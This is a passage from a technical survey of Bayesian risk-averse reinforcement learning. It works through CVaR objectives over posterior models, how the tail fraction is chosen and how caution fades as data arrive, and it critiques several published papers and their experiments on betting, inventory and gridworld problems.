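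A small example disproves their other theorem, that the estimated cost, after optimising the thresholds, is an upper bound on the true nested cost. The estimate therefore doesn't always err on the safe side. In the example, a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, each equally likely, and ε = 0.5. The agent watches one toss at no cost, then calls the next one and incurs a cost of 3 if it is wrong. Calling the side the coin favours has an expected cost of 1, and calling the other side has an expected cost of 2. After the first toss, there is a 2/3 probability that the coin favours the side that came up, so calling that side has a tail cost of (1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 1) / 0.5 = 1.67. The approximation gives 1, because it uses the right call under each bias.

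The approximation can also be too low when there are no decisions. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and the agent incurs a cost of 5 if the first toss is tails and another 5 if the second is heads. The expected total is 5 under either bias, so this is another hedge across time. The exact nested cost at ε = 0.5 is 5.88, because one toss reveals little about the coin. The approximation gives 5.5 because it follows the same model through both steps, which accounts for part of the hedge. The proof fails at its last step, which replaces an average over the updated posterior with the cost under a single model.

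Lin and colleagues report one comparison, on a betting problem, in which the estimate stayed at or above the value from their exact method. The gap exceeded 12 per cent for six of the 11 priors they tried and reached 33 per cent for one, though they call it small.

### Betting and stocking

Lin and colleagues tested their methods on two problems with six steps each. In the first, a gambler bets 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 units per round. A win pays twice the bet and a loss costs the bet, so betting is profitable on average if the probability of winning is above 1/3. The gambler starts with a uniform prior over six possible win probabilities, from 0.1 to 0.9, and updates it using a record of past bets. In the second, a warehouse manager must decide how much stock to order without knowing the average demand. Each unsold unit costs 4 per period, and each unit of unmet demand costs 6.

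They generated 100 data sets for each setting, mostly with 10 observations each, and computed a policy from each data set. They measured each policy's average cost in the true environment. The table gives the mean over the 100 data sets, with the variance in brackets, and negative costs are winnings.

| Plan | Betting, win probability 0.45 | Betting, win probability 0.55 | Inventory, average demand 12 |
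|---|---|---|---|
| BR-MDP, exact, ε = 0.6 | −8.82 (9.92) | −17.83 (8.24) | 81.63 (5.15) |
| BR-MDP, approximate, ε = 0.6 | −8.26 (11.42) | −17.16 (6.50) | 83.55 (12.82) |
| Maximum likelihood | −6.30 (26.46) | −17.95 (34.22) | 84.44 (54.17) |
| BR-MDP, exact, worst case (ε → 0) | −2.38 (7.02) | −4.25 (4.49) | 83.25 (3.46) |
| Distributionally robust | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 99.77 (0.00) |

The maximum-likelihood plan assumes the best-fitting model is correct. The distributionally robust plan optimizes for the worst of the models sampled from the posterior, so with 10 observations it never bets.

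The exact method took 66 seconds on the betting problem and 49 minutes on the inventory problem, while the approximation took 5 seconds and just under 4 minutes. The maximum-likelihood and distributionally robust plans took less than 3 seconds on either problem. The approximate policies did nearly as well as the exact ones even though their cost estimates were sometimes far off, because a policy depends only on how the estimates rank the actions.

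The variances measure how much a plan's quality depends on the data set it received, not how much the gambler's luck varies between episodes. At a win probability of 0.45, betting 5 in every round wins 10.5 on average. The maximum-likelihood gambler did this for 60 data sets and never bet for the other 40, where it estimated the win probability to be below 1/3. That alone produces the mean of −6.30 and the variance of 26.46. About 27 such misleading data sets would be expected, rather than 40, so this batch was unusually unfavourable, though every plan faced the same data. At a win probability of 0.55, the variance of 34.22 corresponds to betting for 90 data sets, which would give a mean of −17.55, so the reported −17.95 may be a misprint.

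The BR-MDP gambler does better on the misleading data sets because it keeps learning. Lin and colleagues describe it as holding back at first and betting once it has seen more results. A Bayesian agent that maximised its average return would do this too, but they did not include one. This agent's bets do not affect what it learns, so its best policy is to bet 5 whenever the posterior mean is above 1/3. With 40 misleading data sets out of 100, that policy would have a mean cost of about −9.0, slightly better than the cautious plan's −8.82. The advantage over maximum likelihood therefore seems to come from using and updating the posterior rather than from the tail. The paper's histograms also support this, since costs rose as ε fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.01.

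Lin and colleagues also compare the worst-case BR-MDP with the distributionally robust plan. They attribute the difference between −2.38 and 0 to nesting, but rounding explains it better. The prior allows a win probability of 0.1, and no finite record of bets can rule that out. A true worst-case agent would therefore never bet, with or without nesting. The exact method bets in some cases because it rounds posterior probabilities to multiples of 0.1, so an unlikely model's probability can become zero.

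With 100 observations, the plans that do not prepare for the worst case had similar mean costs. At a win probability of 0.45, the means were −9.26 for the exact BR-MDP at ε = 0.6, −9.13 for the approximation and −9.45 for maximum likelihood. At 0.55, they were −18.12, −17.89 and −18.25. Maximum likelihood now had the lowest mean cost in both cases, but its results still varied a little more between data sets, with variances of 9.92 and 6.92 against 7.51 and 5.90 for the exact BR-MDP.

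## Bayesian risk with incoming data: how caution fades

Lin and colleagues could plan only a few steps ahead because the values they compute depend on the posterior, which changes with every observation. Later versions of the Bayesian risk MDP have an infinite horizon, and in most of them the agent holds the posterior fixed while planning, then updates it and plans again when new data arrive. The agent becomes less cautious as the posterior narrows. But the posterior may never narrow, because a cautious agent can avoid the actions it most needs to learn about.

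### Planning with a fixed posterior

In the infinite-horizon form, the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, and the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of CVaR_ε( E[ r + γV(s′) | m, s, a ] ), with m ~ b

The posterior b is the same at every step, as if the agent drew a fresh model from it each time it acted. Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, prove that this equation has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction. If two guesses at V differ by at most d in any state, the expectations inside CVaR differ by at most γd, and neither CVaR nor the choice of the best action can widen that gap. Each application of the right-hand side therefore multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 applications remove at least 99 per cent of the error.

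The state is now only the physical state, whereas Lin and colleagues' exact method needed thousands of posteriors for each physical state. The problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP with a rectangular ambiguity set, in which the adversary reweights the posterior separately for each state and action.

The drawback is that the plan gives no value to information. Suppose action A always pays 0.5. Action B pays 1 at every step under a good model, which has posterior probability 0.9, and 0 under a bad one. At ε = 0.15, the tail consists of the bad model's 0.1 probability and 0.05 from the good model, so B has a CVaR of 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 per step. The agent therefore always chooses A, for a discounted total of 5 at γ = 0.9. An agent that included the posterior in the state would take into account that trying B once reveals which model is true. Trying B and then taking the better action is worth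 10 under the good model and 4.5 under the bad one, so the CVaR of that plan is (0.1 × 4.5 + 0.05 × 10)/0.15 = 6.3. At ε = 0.1 or below, the tail contains only the bad model, so the plan's CVaR falls to 4.5 and this agent would also choose A.

Drawing a new model at every step also discards the connection between steps. At ε = 1 the equation reduces to planning with the average model, which did poorly in experiments by Chen and Bowling and by Rigter and colleagues. At smaller ε it is the no-learning case of the earlier hedge across time, whose nested value was 0. The argument from time consistency is also weaker, because the plan is consistent only while the posterior stays the same, and each update can make the agent abandon it.

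Lin and Zhou (2023), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, keep the posterior in the state. Their equation is also a contraction, but there are infinitely many posteriors, so they solve it for a finite set and repeatedly add posteriors that the agent could reach next. They tested the method on a path-planning problem, with 200 data sets from one true environment. The table gives the mean cost over data sets and the average cost for the worst 5 per cent of them:

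| Plan | Mean, 10 observations | Worst 5%, 10 observations | Mean, 1,000 observations | Worst 5%, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 67.51 | 75.67 | 65.18 | 66.14 |
| ε = 0.2 | 66.02 | 79.97 | 65.17 | 66.26 |
| ε = 1 | 70.06 | 85.72 | 64.15 | 66.34 |
| Most likely model | 82.59 | 94.10 | 64.31 | 67.55 |

The most cautious plan's tail cost was 10 lower than the risk-neutral plan's with 10 observations, but only 0.2 lower with 1,000. Caution even lowered the mean cost when data were scarce, which can happen because every data set came from the same environment rather than from a new one drawn from the prior. With 1,000 observations, caution raised the mean cost by about 1. Each cautious plan took more than 40 minutes to compute, compared with one minute for the plan based on the most likely model.

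### Learning from a stream of data

Wang and Zhou use the fixed-posterior equation in a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The agent learns in simulation while observations arrive from a real system that someone else controls. Each stage has four steps:

1. Receive a batch of real transitions and add them to the counts that define a Dirichlet posterior for each state and action.
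2. For every state and action, draw N transition models from the posterior and compute the expected reward-to-go under each, using the current Q.
3. Average the worst εN of these values, rounding εN up.
4. Move Q(s, a) part of the way towards that average, and repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times before the next batch.

As in the k-of-N game, this estimate is too optimistic on average when N is finite. The algorithm therefore raises N for a state and action when new data contain no information about them, and lowers N, but never below a minimum, when the data contain some. The error vanishes in both cases, because the posterior shrinks to a point or N grows without limit.

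The posterior for a state-action pair converges to the truth if the real system visits that pair infinitely often. Otherwise, the posterior eventually stops changing, and the agent stays cautious about that pair. Wang and Zhou prove that, under the usual conditions on step sizes, Q converges to the solution for the resulting mix of posteriors. If the data cover every pair infinitely often, this solution gives the true optimal values.

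They also bound the difference between the cautious and true optimal values. The bound shrinks as O^(−1/3), where O is the number of observations of the least observed state and action. Its constants are so large that, with 10 states, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, O must reach about 16 billion before the bound falls below the largest possible error.

One of the two test problems is a guessing game with ten coins of unknown bias. The agent bets 1 on whether the next toss will show more or fewer heads than the last, or declines to bet. The other problem involves a warehouse with an average demand of 3 units per period. In both, the cautious agents earned less on average than a risk-neutral Bayesian agent, but their earnings varied less. The cautious agents also beat two distributionally robust methods on both measures, but those methods kept a fixed ambiguity set and did not use the new data, so the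 comparison mostly shows the benefit of updating.

In a separate warehouse test, all the methods used the same fixed data set while the true demand varied. When demand was below 3, the cautious agents did better than the risk-neutral one but worse than the robust ones. At other levels they did better than the robust ones, so here CVaR was a compromise between the mean and the worst case.

### The rate at which caution fades

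In a later paper, *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou replace the loose bound with an exact limit. The limit is easiest to derive for a single decision. Suppose an action has a known reward r and leads to one of several states with known values but unknown probabilities. Let τ be the standard deviation of the next state's value. After n observations, the posterior for the average next value is approximately normal, centred on the sample average with standard deviation τ/√n.

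The CVaR of a standard normal variable is the integral of xφ(x) up to the ε-quantile, divided by ε. Here φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Since the derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), the result is −k, where

k = φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)) / ε

The cautious value is therefore about

r + γ · (sample average − k · τ/√n)

The sample average is right on average, so the agent understates the value by γkτ/√n on average. For example, let the next state be worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, which makes τ equal to 5, and let γ be 0.9:

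| ε | k | Understatement, n = 100 | Understatement, n = 10,000 | Data sets that give too low a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 99.6% |

Four times as much data halves the understatement. The understatement guards against random error in the sample average, which has standard deviation τ/√n and so shrinks at the same rate. The last column therefore doesn't depend on n, and the agent is about as likely to be too optimistic after 10,000 observations as after 100. The paper says that the bias keeps the cautious value at or below the true one, but in the example at ε = 0.1, the cautious value exceeds the true one for 4 per cent of data sets.

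The general theorem covers a fixed policy π in an MDP with known rewards. Let P be the matrix of its true transition probabilities, N the total number of observations and I the identity matrix. As N grows,

√N · (I − γP) · (cautious value − true value) → Normal( −γkσ, γ²σ² )

independently for each state, where σ is the τ of that state divided by the square root of the state's share of the data. Inverting I − γP adds up the understatements along the agent's future path. If the understatement is c in every state, the total is c/(1 − γ), or 10c at γ = 0.9. (The paper's restatement of the theorem as a formula for the cautious value has the wrong sign on this term.) In a simulation with 500 data sets of each size, from 10,000 to a million observations, the errors approached the predicted distribution.

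The theorem requires every state, paired with the action π takes there, to receive a fixed share of the data. This holds if the agent follows π and keeps returning to every state. It does not hold for an action the agent has stopped taking, because n stops growing and the penalty stays the same. In the example with actions A and B, an agent that always takes A still has no data on B after a million steps, so it is as cautious about B as it was at the start.

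### Exploring by accident

Wang and Zhou acknowledge in their first paper that if a greedy policy generates the data, some actions may get few observations and the posterior may not converge. They avoid this problem by having someone else choose the data. In the online setting of *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent collects its own data. Before each episode, it draws n models from the posterior and solves the fixed-posterior equation with CVaR computed over those models. It follows the resulting policy for the episode and then updates the posterior.

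In the experiments and most of the proofs, n is 1/ε, rounded up. At ε = 0.1 the agent draws ten models and, for each state and action, uses the worst of the ten. At ε = 1 it draws one model and trusts it, which is Thompson sampling, a standard method of exploration. A single draw is often too favourable to an uncertain action, so the agent tries that action and learns about it. With more draws, all of them have to be favourable. In the example, the agent tries B only if every sampled model is good:

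| ε | Models drawn | Exact CVaR of B per step | Chance of trying B in an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0.003% |

An agent that computed CVaR exactly would never try B in the last three rows. The sampling agent soon tries it at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.01 it would take about 38,000 episodes on average to do so. Its exploration comes entirely from errors in estimating the tail, so a more accurate estimate would make it learn less. The first paper's algorithm instead draws more models for the actions with the fewest observations.

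### Two kinds of regret

Most of the paper's proofs concern a simpler problem, the contextual bandit. In each round the agent sees a context, such as a patient's characteristics, and chooses one of several actions. Its choice affects the immediate reward but not the next context. The paper measures performance in two ways:

- **Conventional regret** is the total expected reward that the agent loses by not choosing the truly best action in each round.
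- **Bayesian risk regret** compares CVaRs under the agent's current posterior. In each round it is the highest CVaR of any action minus the CVaR of the action chosen.

An agent that always chose the action with the highest CVaR would have zero Bayesian risk regret, even if it never learned anything. In the example at ε = 0.1, it would take A forever, losing 0.5 per step if B is good. A bound on Bayesian risk regret therefore limits the error from sampling the tail, but does not show that the agent finds the best action.

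For T rounds or steps, the bounds grow as follows:

| Bound | Growth with T | Growth as ε falls | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian risk regret, bandit | √T · ln T | 1/ε | ε at most 0.5 |
| Conventional regret, bandit | √(T ln³ T) | exponential in 1/ε | wider sampling |
| Conventional regret, MDP | √(T ln T) | √ln(1/ε) | exploration bonus |

All three grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. (These bounds limit regret on average or with high probability, while *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* bounds the tail of regret itself.)

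The exponential in the second row has the same cause as the long wait for B. The proof requires all n samples for the best action to be favourable at once, and the probability of that falls exponentially as n grows. At ε = 0.1 the constant in the bound exceeds 10¹⁴. Since the agent can lose at most 1 per round, the bound is informative only after more than 10³⁰ rounds. The bound also applies only if the agent draws its samples from a wider distribution than its posterior.

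For MDPs, Wang and Zhou prove a bound only for a variant of the sampling algorithm that adds a bonus to the value of each action, with larger bonuses for actions with fewer observations. The proof relies on the value estimates staying above the true optimal values, so this agent is optimistic rather than cautious. With 16 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, the bonus is more than 50 times the largest amount CVaR can subtract, so ε hardly affects the bound. The bound should also grow with the number of actions, but one lemma in the proof accounts only for the number of states.

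Forcing the agent to act at random a fixed share of the time would also guarantee data on every action, but the random actions would keep lowering its reward, so its regret would grow in proportion to T. Another possibility is to change the risk measure. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* uses a quantile of the posterior. Unlike CVaR, which never exceeds the mean, a quantile can lie above it and so favour uncertain actions.

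### The online experiments

For the bandit experiment in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou used ten actions and three-dimensional contexts and averaged the results over 200 runs. The versions with wider sampling, which have the conventional regret guarantee, did far worse than the plain ones because they explored too much. Among the plain versions, ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.2 had lower conventional regret than Thompson sampling. At ε = 0.1, the agent had the lowest regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. It did well early by choosing actions it already knew to be good, but kept losing reward because it was slow to learn about the others.

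The other experiment used a version of Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes. The player slips sideways half the time, and each attempt to escape a hole succeeds with a fixed probability. The agent had to learn the probabilities of slipping and escaping, and where it would restart after reaching the goal. Wang and Zhou ran 500 repetitions for each of four escape probabilities. Agents with ε = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 had lower regret than Thompson sampling at all four.

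The best tail fraction ε rose with the probability of escaping a hole. It was 0.01 at an escape probability of 0.1, 0.1 at 0.2, and 0.2 at both 0.6 and 0.8. When escape is easy, a route through a hole can be a useful shortcut, and a very cautious agent takes longer to discover it. A smaller ε also requires more computation. Thompson sampling took 10 seconds, ε = 0.1 took 34 and ε = 0.01 took 253. In the one case where ε = 0.01 was best, it was only slightly better than ε = 0.1.

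In this game, even a cautious agent can hardly avoid learning. Every move on the ice provides data about slipping, because the probabilities are the same on every square. The agent can learn about escaping only by falling into a hole, but it cannot avoid holes forever. After reaching the goal, it restarts on one of 11 squares at random, and one of these lies between two holes, where any move has at least a 50 per cent chance of ending in a hole.

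## What changes as the tail fraction shrinks

No single tail fraction ε was best for the Frozen Lake player, because the right amount of caution depended on how easily the player could escape from a hole. A designer usually has to choose ε without such a test, which requires knowing what a given value means for the agent. The two extreme values are the easiest to interpret.

### The two ends

At ε = 1, the adversary can multiply each model's posterior probability by at most 1, so it cannot raise any of them. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, it cannot lower any either, and the posterior stays the same. The model-tail value is then the posterior mean, and the best policy is Bayes-optimal. The total-return objective gives the same answer, and so does the nested one if the posterior is part of the state.

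Let v be a policy's expected return under the worst model on a finite list, and let p be that model's posterior probability. Once ε is at or below p, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst model, so the value is exactly v, the lowest any weighted average can be. Once ε is at or below the smallest posterior probability on the list, this holds for every policy, and shrinking ε further changes nothing. With a continuous posterior, the models whose expected returns are within any small distance of the worst still have some positive probability together, so the value approaches the worst case as ε falls but may never reach it.

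As the tail fraction approaches zero, the total-return objective approaches the return of the worst possible episode under any model. The nested objective is instead evaluated under the worst model at each step, which may differ between steps.

### A worst case that data cannot change

Many priors, including the Dirichlet priors in this literature, give some density to every possible transition matrix. Data can make a matrix extremely improbable, but they can't remove it from the support.

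Suppose a machine works with an unknown probability, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, and each success pays 1. After n successes in n attempts, the CVaR of the next attempt's expected reward is ε^(1/(n+1)) · (n+1)/(n+2):

| Successes in a row | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 | ε → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0 |

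If the alternative is a guaranteed 0.5, the agent with ε = 0.001 still refuses the machine after ten successes but uses it after 100. The worst-case agent never uses it.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, more data did not help the worst-case gambler, who placed bets only because of rounding. At a true win probability of 0.45, this gambler won 2.12 on average with 5 past observations, 2.38 with 10 and 1.15 with 100. With ε = 0.6, average winnings rose from 7.83 with 5 observations to 9.26 with 100.

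Sharma and colleagues object to worst-case planning because information that only reweights the models leaves the worst-case objective unchanged. This is true of an agent that recomputes its worst case after each observation, but not of one that commits to a plan. If the statistician with the coin plans for the worst bias and commits, she tosses once and follows the result, for an expected return of −4.33. If she reconsiders after the toss, both biases are still possible, so she ignores the result and answers at random, for an expected return of −6.

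### Where the choice flips

Between the two ends, the CVaR of any one policy changes smoothly, but the best policy can change suddenly. In the three-model example, the bold policy's curve is flat at −10 until ε = 0.1. It then climbs steeply, crosses zero at 0.35, and reaches 0.5 at ε = 0.4 and 6.2 at ε = 1. The cautious policy's curve starts at 2 and rises gently to 3.5. Above ε = 0.4, the two curves are

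bold: 10 − 3.8/ε  cautious: 4 − 0.5/ε

and they cross at ε = 0.55, where both equal 3.09.

Raising ε from 0.54 to 0.56 increases the best available score only from 3.07 to 3.21, but the policy that achieves it changes from one with a mean of 3.5 and a worst case of 2 to one with a mean of 6.2 and a worst case of −10. A designer who looks only at the best score would miss this change, so it helps to compute the runner-up's score as well.

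Randomising between the two policies does not make the jump more gradual here. Both policies do worst under the first model and best under the third, so the CVaR of a mixture is the weighted average of their CVaRs, and one of the pure policies is always at least as good. In the two-pull problem, the two plans rank the models in opposite orders, so a mixture can protect against the worst case of each, and the agent switches to a mixture at ε = 0.73.

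### What a tail fraction promises

By the reweighting form, a policy's mean return under the correct model probabilities is at least its CVaR as long as the posterior understates no model's probability by more than a factor of 1/ε, which is five at ε = 0.2.

Sharma and colleagues want this guarantee to hold for whichever model is true. It does so only if the true model has a posterior probability of at least ε. In their patient problem, ε = 0.2 covers a patient with the most common response profile, which has a prior probability of 0.25. The adversary can raise the probability of each of the other 14 profiles only from 0.0536 to 0.27, so a patient with one of those may do worse than the CVaR. Covering every patient requires an ε of 0.0536 or less, at which point the CVaR equals the worst case.

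With 1,000 equally likely models, meeting the same requirement takes an ε of 0.001, and with a continuous posterior no positive ε is small enough. A weaker guarantee still holds. If the posterior is right, the policy's expected return in the true environment falls below its CVaR with probability at most ε. If the posterior understates probabilities by up to a factor of c, that probability is at most cε. For example, with ε = 0.05 and c = 3, it is at most 15 per cent.

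Errors in a prior can also grow as data arrive. Suppose an agent gives two models equal probability when the right prior is 0.1 and 0.9. It understates the second model's probability by a factor of 1.8, which ε = 0.55 covers. It then sees data that are nine times as likely under the first model. Its posterior for the second model falls to 0.1 when the right value is 0.5, so it now understates that probability by a factor of five. The original guarantee still holds for a plan made at the start and followed throughout, averaged over everything the agent might observe. An agent that recomputes the tail from its updated posterior would need ε = 0.2 for the same protection.

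No tail fraction protects against a model with a prior probability of zero, because CVaR can only multiply a model's probability, and any multiple of zero is zero. Suppose the three-model example leaves out a fourth model, under which the cautious policy earns −50. The policy's CVaR at ε = 0.1 is still 2. If the agent gave that model a probability of 0.01, the CVaR would be (0.01 × (−50) + 0.09 × 2) / 0.1 = −3.2.

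Rajeswaran and colleagues' hopper did cope with torso masses that its training distribution excluded, but ε did not guarantee that.

A catch-all model for everything the designer has not thought of helps only if the designer can specify how it behaves. If the catch-all has probability 0.01 and every policy earns −50 under it, then every policy scores −50 at ε = 0.01 or below, and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

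### The same ε under three objectives

A tail fraction that suits one objective may be far too strict or too lax for another. Suppose an agent can play a set of slot machines once each, or none of them. Each play pays +1 or −1. Each machine is independently either good, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, or bad, with a 40 per cent chance, and the two are equally likely. The agent plays if the package has a positive value, which requires an ε above these levels:

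| Machines | Model-tail | Total-return | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

At ε = 0.5, the model-tail agent plays ten machines, while the other two agents refuse. The model-tail agent takes into account that nearly all the machines being bad is unlikely. The total-return agent does too, but it must also allow for bad luck on good machines. The nested agent judges each machine separately, so it does not consider a larger package safer.

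Sharma and colleagues recommend ε = 0.6 for their patient problem, and Lin and colleagues use 0.6 in most of their experiments. The same value means a different amount of caution in each case, because the nested adversary's limit applies anew at every step.

*Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* proves that a per-step level can be converted into an overall guarantee for a nested objective that uses quantiles. For a fixed policy and S states with independent posteriors, if each step uses the quantile at level 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/S), the policy's true value is at least its nested value in every state at once, with posterior probability at least 1 − ε. For 90 per cent confidence and ten states, the per-step level is 0.0105. Since CVaR never exceeds the quantile at the same level, the guarantee also holds for nested CVaR. A level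 this strict is often unnecessary, because the proof needs the estimates for all the states to hold simultaneously, whereas in practice a good surprise in one state can offset a bad one in another.

### What caution cost in the experiments

Three of the proposals come with figures for both average performance and some measure of bad cases:

| Method and test | Change in ε | Mean return | Bad cases |
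|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt, hopper | 1 to 0.1 | 3,224 to 3,063 | 10th percentile: 1,354 to 2,848 |
| RA-BAMCP, roads | 1 to 0.2 | 50.2 to 38.3 | CVaR at 0.2: 21.5 to 27.8 |
| RA-BAMCP, roads | 1 to 0.03 | 50.2 to 29.6 | CVaR at 0.03: 5.6 to 23.5 |
| RA-BAMCP, betting | 1 to 0.03 | 59.4 to 10.0 | CVaR at 0.03: 0.0 to 10.0 |
| Bayesian risk MDP, betting | 0.6 to near 0 | 8.8 to 2.4 | Standard deviation between data sets: 3.1 to 2.6 |

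The hopper gained about nine points at the 10th percentile for each point of mean return it gave up. For each point given up, the car gained between 0.5 and 0.9 of a point in the tail, and the gambler gained 0.2. The difference probably comes more from the problems than from the algorithms. One way of hopping can suit both light and heavy robots, so the hopper had to give up little mean return. In the betting game, the same bets produce both the high average and the ruinous losses, so the gambler has to stop betting to avoid the losses.

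The last row is the hardest to interpret because Lin and colleagues report neither a risk-neutral Bayesian agent nor a tail average. A smaller spread between data sets isn't necessarily an improvement, since a gambler who never bets has no spread.

Rigter and colleagues also evaluated each agent at tail fractions it was not designed for, which shows how much a poor choice of ε hurts performance. On the roads, the agent designed for ε = 0.2 had a CVaR of 18.91 at ε = 0.03, most of the way from the risk-neutral agent's 5.56 to the 23.51 of the agent designed for ε = 0.03. In the betting game, the agent designed for ε = 0.2 scored 0.00 at ε = 0.03, no better than the risk-neutral agent, because the right behaviour changes from betting to hardly betting as ε falls from 0.2 to 0.03.

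### Choosing a value

The CVaR of any policy rises with ε, so ε = 1 always gives the highest score. A designer therefore cannot choose ε by comparing CVaR scores across its values, and has to compare policies on measures that stay fixed, such as the mean and the average over the worst tenth.

If the list of models is short, the designer can decide which models the agent must be able to cope with and set ε to the smallest posterior probability among them. A designer who instead knows roughly by what factor the prior could be wrong can set 1/ε to that factor. Neither rule shows whether the protection is worth the loss in average performance, so it makes sense to compute policies for several values of ε and find where the chosen policy changes. In the three-model example, there are only two policies to consider, and the exact value of ε matters only near 0.55.

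The right level may also change during learning. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* divides the agent's experience into stretches of random length and sets the quantile level for each state and action at the start of stretch k:

level = max{ 1 − δ · r · ln(2k)/√k, floor }

Here r is how often the agent has tried that action in that state, relative to the average over all state-action pairs, and δ sets how strongly the level responds. The designer chooses the floor, which is the most cautious level the agent may use. With δ = 1 and a low floor, the level for a pair with an average number of visits is 0.05 at k = 10, 0.47 at k = 100 and 0.76 at k = 1,000.

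For a pair with a tenth of the average visits, however, the level is already 0.91 at k = 10. The agent is then optimistic about what it knows least, while still pessimistic about what it knows fairly well. That helps it learn, and the paper proves that its regret grows roughly as √T, both against the true optimum and against the best policy at the floor level. But the agent gets little protection from unfamiliar actions, even early on. CVaR could not follow this schedule because it never exceeds the mean.

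### Exponential utility over models

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use a different setting for caution, a number β in the score

(1/β) · ln Σₘ b(m) · exp( β · E[R | m, π] )

A negative β makes the agent cautious and a positive β makes it seek risk. Near β = 0, the score is about the mean plus β/2 times the variance over models, and as β goes to −∞ it approaches the value under the worst model. The score therefore has the same two limits as CVaR, the mean and the worst case, but every model contributes to it, with no tail cut-off.

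In the three-model example, the ranking of the two policies reverses at β ≈ −0.106. The score can also be written as a reweighting, in which the adversary may choose any probabilities but is penalized for moving away from the posterior. At the β where the ranking reverses, this adversary raises the probability of the bold policy's bad model from 0.1 to 0.41, while the CVaR adversary at ε = 0.55 raises it to 0.18.

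The exponential adversary also changes the probabilities more when more is at stake. If the bold policy's loss were 1,000 instead of 10, its score at the same β would be about −978, almost the worst case, while its CVaR at ε = 0.55 would be −177. This could be an advantage when a disaster is possible. But β depends on the units of reward, so a designer who multiplies all rewards by ten has to divide β by ten to get the same decisions. β also doesn't correspond to a fixed limit on how wrong the posterior may be. Sharma and colleagues prefer CVaR partly because exponential measures can lead to clearly absurd decisions.

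For small problems, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis keep a separate value table for each model and work backwards, choosing in each state the action with the highest average utility over models. This is an approximation, for the same reason that backward induction fails on the model-tail objective. For larger problems, they use a policy gradient in which each model's weight is proportional to b(m) · exp(β · E[R | m, π]). They estimate the exponential from simulated returns, and because it is convex, noise in those returns makes the estimate too high on average. Models with more variable returns therefore get too much weight, which makes the agent averse to some of the randomness within each model that the objective is supposed to average out.

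Their experiments offer little guidance on how to set β. In a gridworld, the cautious and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, apart from a small difference in the number of falls, while the risk-seeking agents had higher regret. In an option-pricing problem, the agents with β = −0.1 and −0.01 behaved much like a risk-neutral one, and the agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious. That agent should have been the least cautious of the three, because its β is the closest to risk-neutral. Training problems are therefore a more likely explanation than the objective.

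### CVaR over a set of distributions

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use one setting for chance and another for ignorance. They apply CVaR to outcomes, with a tail fraction τ. They argue that this alone is unsafe when the learner has only an estimate of the outcome probabilities, because the adversary can only reweight that estimate, and the truth may lie beyond its reach. They therefore replace the estimate with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. It contains every distribution under which the observed data are at least α times as probable as under the best-fitting one. The agent then chooses the action that minimises

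the largest value, over all q in the set, of E_q[ (loss − v)⁺ ]

where v is the threshold from the threshold form of CVaR.

At α = 1, the set contains only the best-fitting distribution, so the rule is ordinary CVaR on that estimate. At τ = 1, the agent minimises its expected loss under the worst distribution in the set. As α goes to 0, the set grows to include every distribution, and the agent plans for the worst conceivable outcome regardless of the data. The same problem arises when ε is near 0 and the prior covers everything.

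Their driving experiment has a short route through three hazardous cells and a longer, safe detour. The short route is better on average, but each hazardous cell carries a crash risk of roughly 10 per cent, so about 27 per cent of drives on that route end in a crash. Each agent plans from a fixed data set with k observations of each hazardous cell. An agent that maximised expected reward under the best estimates always took the short route. An agent that applied CVaR to those estimates took it whenever the data contained no crash, because the estimated crash probability was then zero. The agent with credal sets never crashed at any k.

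Löhr and colleagues did not test an agent with a posterior, which might have done as well. By the formula for the unreliable machine, a Bayesian with a uniform prior and ε = 0.1 would plan for a crash probability of 0.26 in a cell after ten safe observations. A credal set with α = 0.05 also extends to 0.26, but it doesn't require a prior.

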